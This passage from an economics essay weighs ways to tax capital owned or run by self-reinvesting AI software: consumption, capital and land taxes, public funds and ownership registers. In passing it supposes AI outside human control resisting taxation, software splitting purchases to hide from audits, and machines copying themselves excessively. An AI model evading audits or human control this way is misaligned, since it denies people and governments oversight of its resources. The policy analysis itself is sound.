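The Chronicle article urges Congress to raise the minimum anyway. The Institute for Policy Studies expects no such law soon because charities lobby against it. Profitable automated companies could presumably afford to spend more on lobbying than charities do.

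### Why a consumption tax would miss the machines

Taxes on wages raise little once machines do most of the work. In *Public finance in the age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) recommend that governments then rely mainly on taxing consumption, as long as people still do most of the buying. A consumption tax reaches money from wages, profits and rents without discouraging saving. In their model, a constant 25 percent tax on consumption has the same effect as a 20 percent tax on wages plus a one-time 20 percent tax on existing wealth.

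But a consumption tax raises nothing from capital that never pays for anyone's consumption. In the earlier economy of 100 people, a tax of a fifth of people's spending would raise 13 units if they owned equal shares of the capital and spent 65. If nobody owned the capital, they would spend 5 and the tax would raise 1, all of it from people with $12,500 a year. The software would pay no net tax on its chips, because value-added tax, the usual consumption tax, refunds the tax businesses pay on their purchases.

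Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI tokens in the same way at this stage, charging final users and exempting businesses. A student would pay the tax on an hour with an AI tutor, but a business running software on the same computers to design another data centre would not.

Taxes on company profits can also favour reinvestment. If the data-centre company described at the start pays its $15 million surplus to shareholders, it first owes 21 percent in US federal tax, or $3.15 million. It may owe nothing if it buys more chips instead, because a 2025 law permanently lets companies deduct the full cost of such equipment in the year they buy it.

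### Harvesting capital

Korinek and Lockwood propose taxing capital directly once machines absorb a growing share of output. In their model, an AI system owns all the capital and spends some of what it produces on its own goals. The government can't tax that spending, but it takes a fraction of the rest for people, and whatever remains becomes next year's capital. Korinek and Lockwood compare the tax to harvesting, since taking more now leaves less to grow.

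In the simplest version, the best tax rate is 1 − β, where β is the weight people give to next year's wellbeing compared with this year's. If β is 0.96, the rate is 4 percent, however productive the machines are. A more general formula is

tax rate = 1 − β^σ × (γ*A*)^(σ − 1)

Here γ*A* is what one unit of capital becomes in a year after the AI's own spending but before tax, and σ measures how willing people are to let their consumption vary over time. The simplest version sets σ to 1. If σ is 0.5 and γ*A* is 1.2, the best rate is about 11 percent. People who prefer steady living standards take more now, since fast growth will make them richer later.

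The table starts with 100 units of capital that become 120 before tax.

| Tax rate | Yearly growth of capital | People receive in year 1 | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 15.2% | 4.8 | 17 | 71 |
| 11% | 6.8% | 13.2 | 24 | 46 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The lowest rate gives people more than the middle rate only from the fifteenth year on, so someone aged 80 might reasonably prefer 11 percent. Even the 4 percent rate takes about a quarter of the first year's profit, because the tax applies to all the capital.

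In the model, the AI never tries to avoid the tax. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, asks why AI outside human control would let people tax it. He is less worried if people stay in control, because most countries already tax capital income, and he thinks such taxes make an economic system more legitimate. A self-reinvesting company might fall between his two cases. No person would direct it, but it would need courts to enforce its contracts and a utility to sell it power, so a government that controlled both could probably collect the tax.

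A land tax would be harder to avoid and wouldn't reduce the supply of land. In the earlier example where machines owned the land, taxing away all the rent and sharing it equally would raise each person's income from about 0.25 to 8.5, the same as if people owned the land themselves. But officials would have to separate the land's value from the value of the buildings on it, and the tax wouldn't capture profits from chips or software.

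### Taxing activity detached from people

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Full-Stack Alignment* higher taxes on "human-detached" activity, such as financial speculation in which one trader's gain is another's loss, and on "human-antagonistic" activity, such as selling addictive products. These taxes would apply to what machines buy and sell rather than how much they own.

A tax office could identify detached activity by tracing each sale toward a final consumer. Suppose a power station sells 30 percent of its electricity to homes and 70 percent to data centres. If the data centres sell 60 percent of their computing to people and the rest to companies that serve only machines, then 72 percent of the electricity ultimately serves people (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60). The higher rate would apply to the other 28 percent. If the chain had a hundred layers of companies, the tax office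 would need sales records from every layer.

An addictive app would pass that test, because people buy it. Edelman and colleagues want to judge benefit instead, using "thick models of value", which are structured accounts of what people care about and why. They don't specify who would make the final decision. In one experiment they cite, an AI interviewed Americans about the values that should guide ChatGPT's answers to difficult personal questions, and 89 percent thought the process and result were fair. That is encouraging, but classifying a steel order is a very different task, and companies would have money at stake. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that such methods remain mostly theoretical and would need to resist manipulation.

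Taxing the profits a company keeps would avoid most of these judgments. The United States already charges some companies 20 percent on earnings that they retain beyond the reasonable needs of the business to help shareholders avoid tax. But a company can usually avoid this charge by showing a definite plan to expand, and self-reinvesting software would always have such a plan.

Governments could also limit the resources machines use. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that economies should pursue wellbeing instead of growth, and proposes caps on resources such as data centres' energy. In the earlier example of an economy with 100 units of electricity, the software's bids drove the care company out of business. If the government limited the software to chips that use 20 units, people could still buy about 27 care services,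 compared with 33 before the software arrived. A badly designed cap could also restrict the AI tutor, so officials would have to decide which computing served people.

### Public ownership

A government that owns shares can receive capital income without taxing it. Norway puts its oil revenue into a fund that invests abroad and held about 21 trillion kroner ($2.1 trillion) at the end of 2025. Norway's rule is to spend, over time, no more than the fund's expected return after inflation, which it estimates at 3 percent. Three percent of the fund is about $11,000 a year for each Norwegian, and the money goes into the ordinary budget to pay for services such as hospitals and pensions.

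Alaska's Permanent Fund, built from the state's oil income, holds more than $80 billion. Each year the state can withdraw 5 percent of the fund's five-year average value. Most of that pays for public services, but residents also get a yearly dividend. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, roughly a quarter of what the older formula in state law would have produced. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the legislature can decide the amount each year, so the dividend depends on politics even though it is popular.

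If a public fund owned a fifth of the capital in the economy of 100 people and received its full share of the 75-unit surplus, it could pay everyone $37,500 a year, three times the typical wage. But if the companies reinvested everything, the fund would receive nothing, and a fifth of the votes might not be enough to force a dividend. A fund that earned 8 percent and paid out 3 percent would grow only 4.8 percent a year, so its share of capital would slowly shrink if private capital paid out nothing.

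Korinek and Lockwood favour buying such stakes early, partly as insurance. If AI replaces workers, the shares should become more valuable just as wages disappear. The shares earn little if AI falls short of expectations, but wages then keep supporting people and tax revenue.

Some recent plans would give people or charities a stake without creating a government fund:

- **Children's accounts:** a 2025 US law offers $1,000 in an investment account to each American child born from 2025 to 2028.
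- **Anthropic's fund:** in October 2026 the company proposed putting 5 percent of its shares into a fund for public benefit. Its stockholders have to approve the plan, and the fund can't use the shares for lobbying or political giving, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Commits 5% Of Its Shares For Public Benefit*.
- **SpaceX shares:** Musk promised to give every American child one share of the company in 2027, as reported in The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026).

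All three are small compared with the loss of most wages. The children's $1,000 would grow to about $4,000 in 18 years at 8 percent. A share that pays no dividend gives a child nothing to spend until she sells it, which ends her ownership of that part of the company.

O'Neill and colleagues would go further and turn the leading AI laboratories into collectively owned nonprofits. That would prevent shareholders from taking the gains. But nonprofits can also accumulate wealth, as many foundations have, so their charters would still need to require payouts.

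### Registers and audits

Tax officials can't apply a special levy to ownerless capital unless they can find it. Since 2016, Britain has had a public register of the people who control companies, usually by holding more than 25 percent of the shares or votes. A company can report that nobody meets the test, which might mean that it has many small shareholders or no human owners. European Union rules require companies without an identifiable owner to list senior managers instead, so a register could name someone who has no right to the profits. The United States exempts companies formed there from reporting their owners to the Treasury.

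A better register would list who can claim a company's income and how much they received that year. American foundations already publish something similar. Anyone can read the Musk Foundation's tax return and learn what assets it has, how many hours its directors work and whether it gave to a donor-advised fund whose spending it could advise on.

Audits could also show whether automated companies sold mainly to people or to one another. Italy has required most businesses to send their invoices through a government system since 2019, so its government could already have much of the necessary information. But software could disguise its purchases by splitting them among many companies. Based on Ely and Szentes's model, even accurate audits might only slow the spread of machines that make too many copies.

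### Moving abroad, slower growth and independent governments

Companies may respond to a levy by building their next data centre in another country. But the untaxed share of automated capital could grow even if no company moved. If a tenth of all automated capital were in countries without a levy and grew 8 percent a year, while the rest grew 5 percent, the untaxed part would be half of the total after 78 years. A country can usually put pressure on foreign companies by threatening to shut them out of its market, but this threat would have little effect on companies that sold only to other machines abroad.

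International cooperation on taxing multinationals has been only partly successful. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 to a minimum tax of 15 percent on large multinationals' profits, but a deal in January 2026 exempted groups with American parent companies from its main enforcement rules. The minimum tax also excludes a share of profit based on physical assets, which would help a company that owns many servers. Taxes on land and electricity use are harder to avoid without closing a data centre.

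Slower growth hurts people if they will eventually receive the output. *The Autonomy Paradox*, another mathematical model of self-improving capital, weighs a profit tax that keeps people above a survival level against the investment it discourages. Slower growth is a much weaker objection when the capital never pays out, since people lose nothing directly if a closed loop of mines and robot factories grows more slowly. They may even gain if it stops outbidding them for electricity.

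A tax on machines may be least effective at keeping governments responsive to their citizens, because the revenue would itself make the state less dependent on them. Edelman and colleagues point out that states living on oil income have often neglected their citizens. Officials might keep the rate low to increase future revenue, or spend the money on government data centres. Paying the money directly to people would give voters a reason to defend the tax, but Alaska's legislature cut its residents' dividend even though they could vote. A constitutional right to a fixed share would be harder to cut, provided the courts could still make the government pay.
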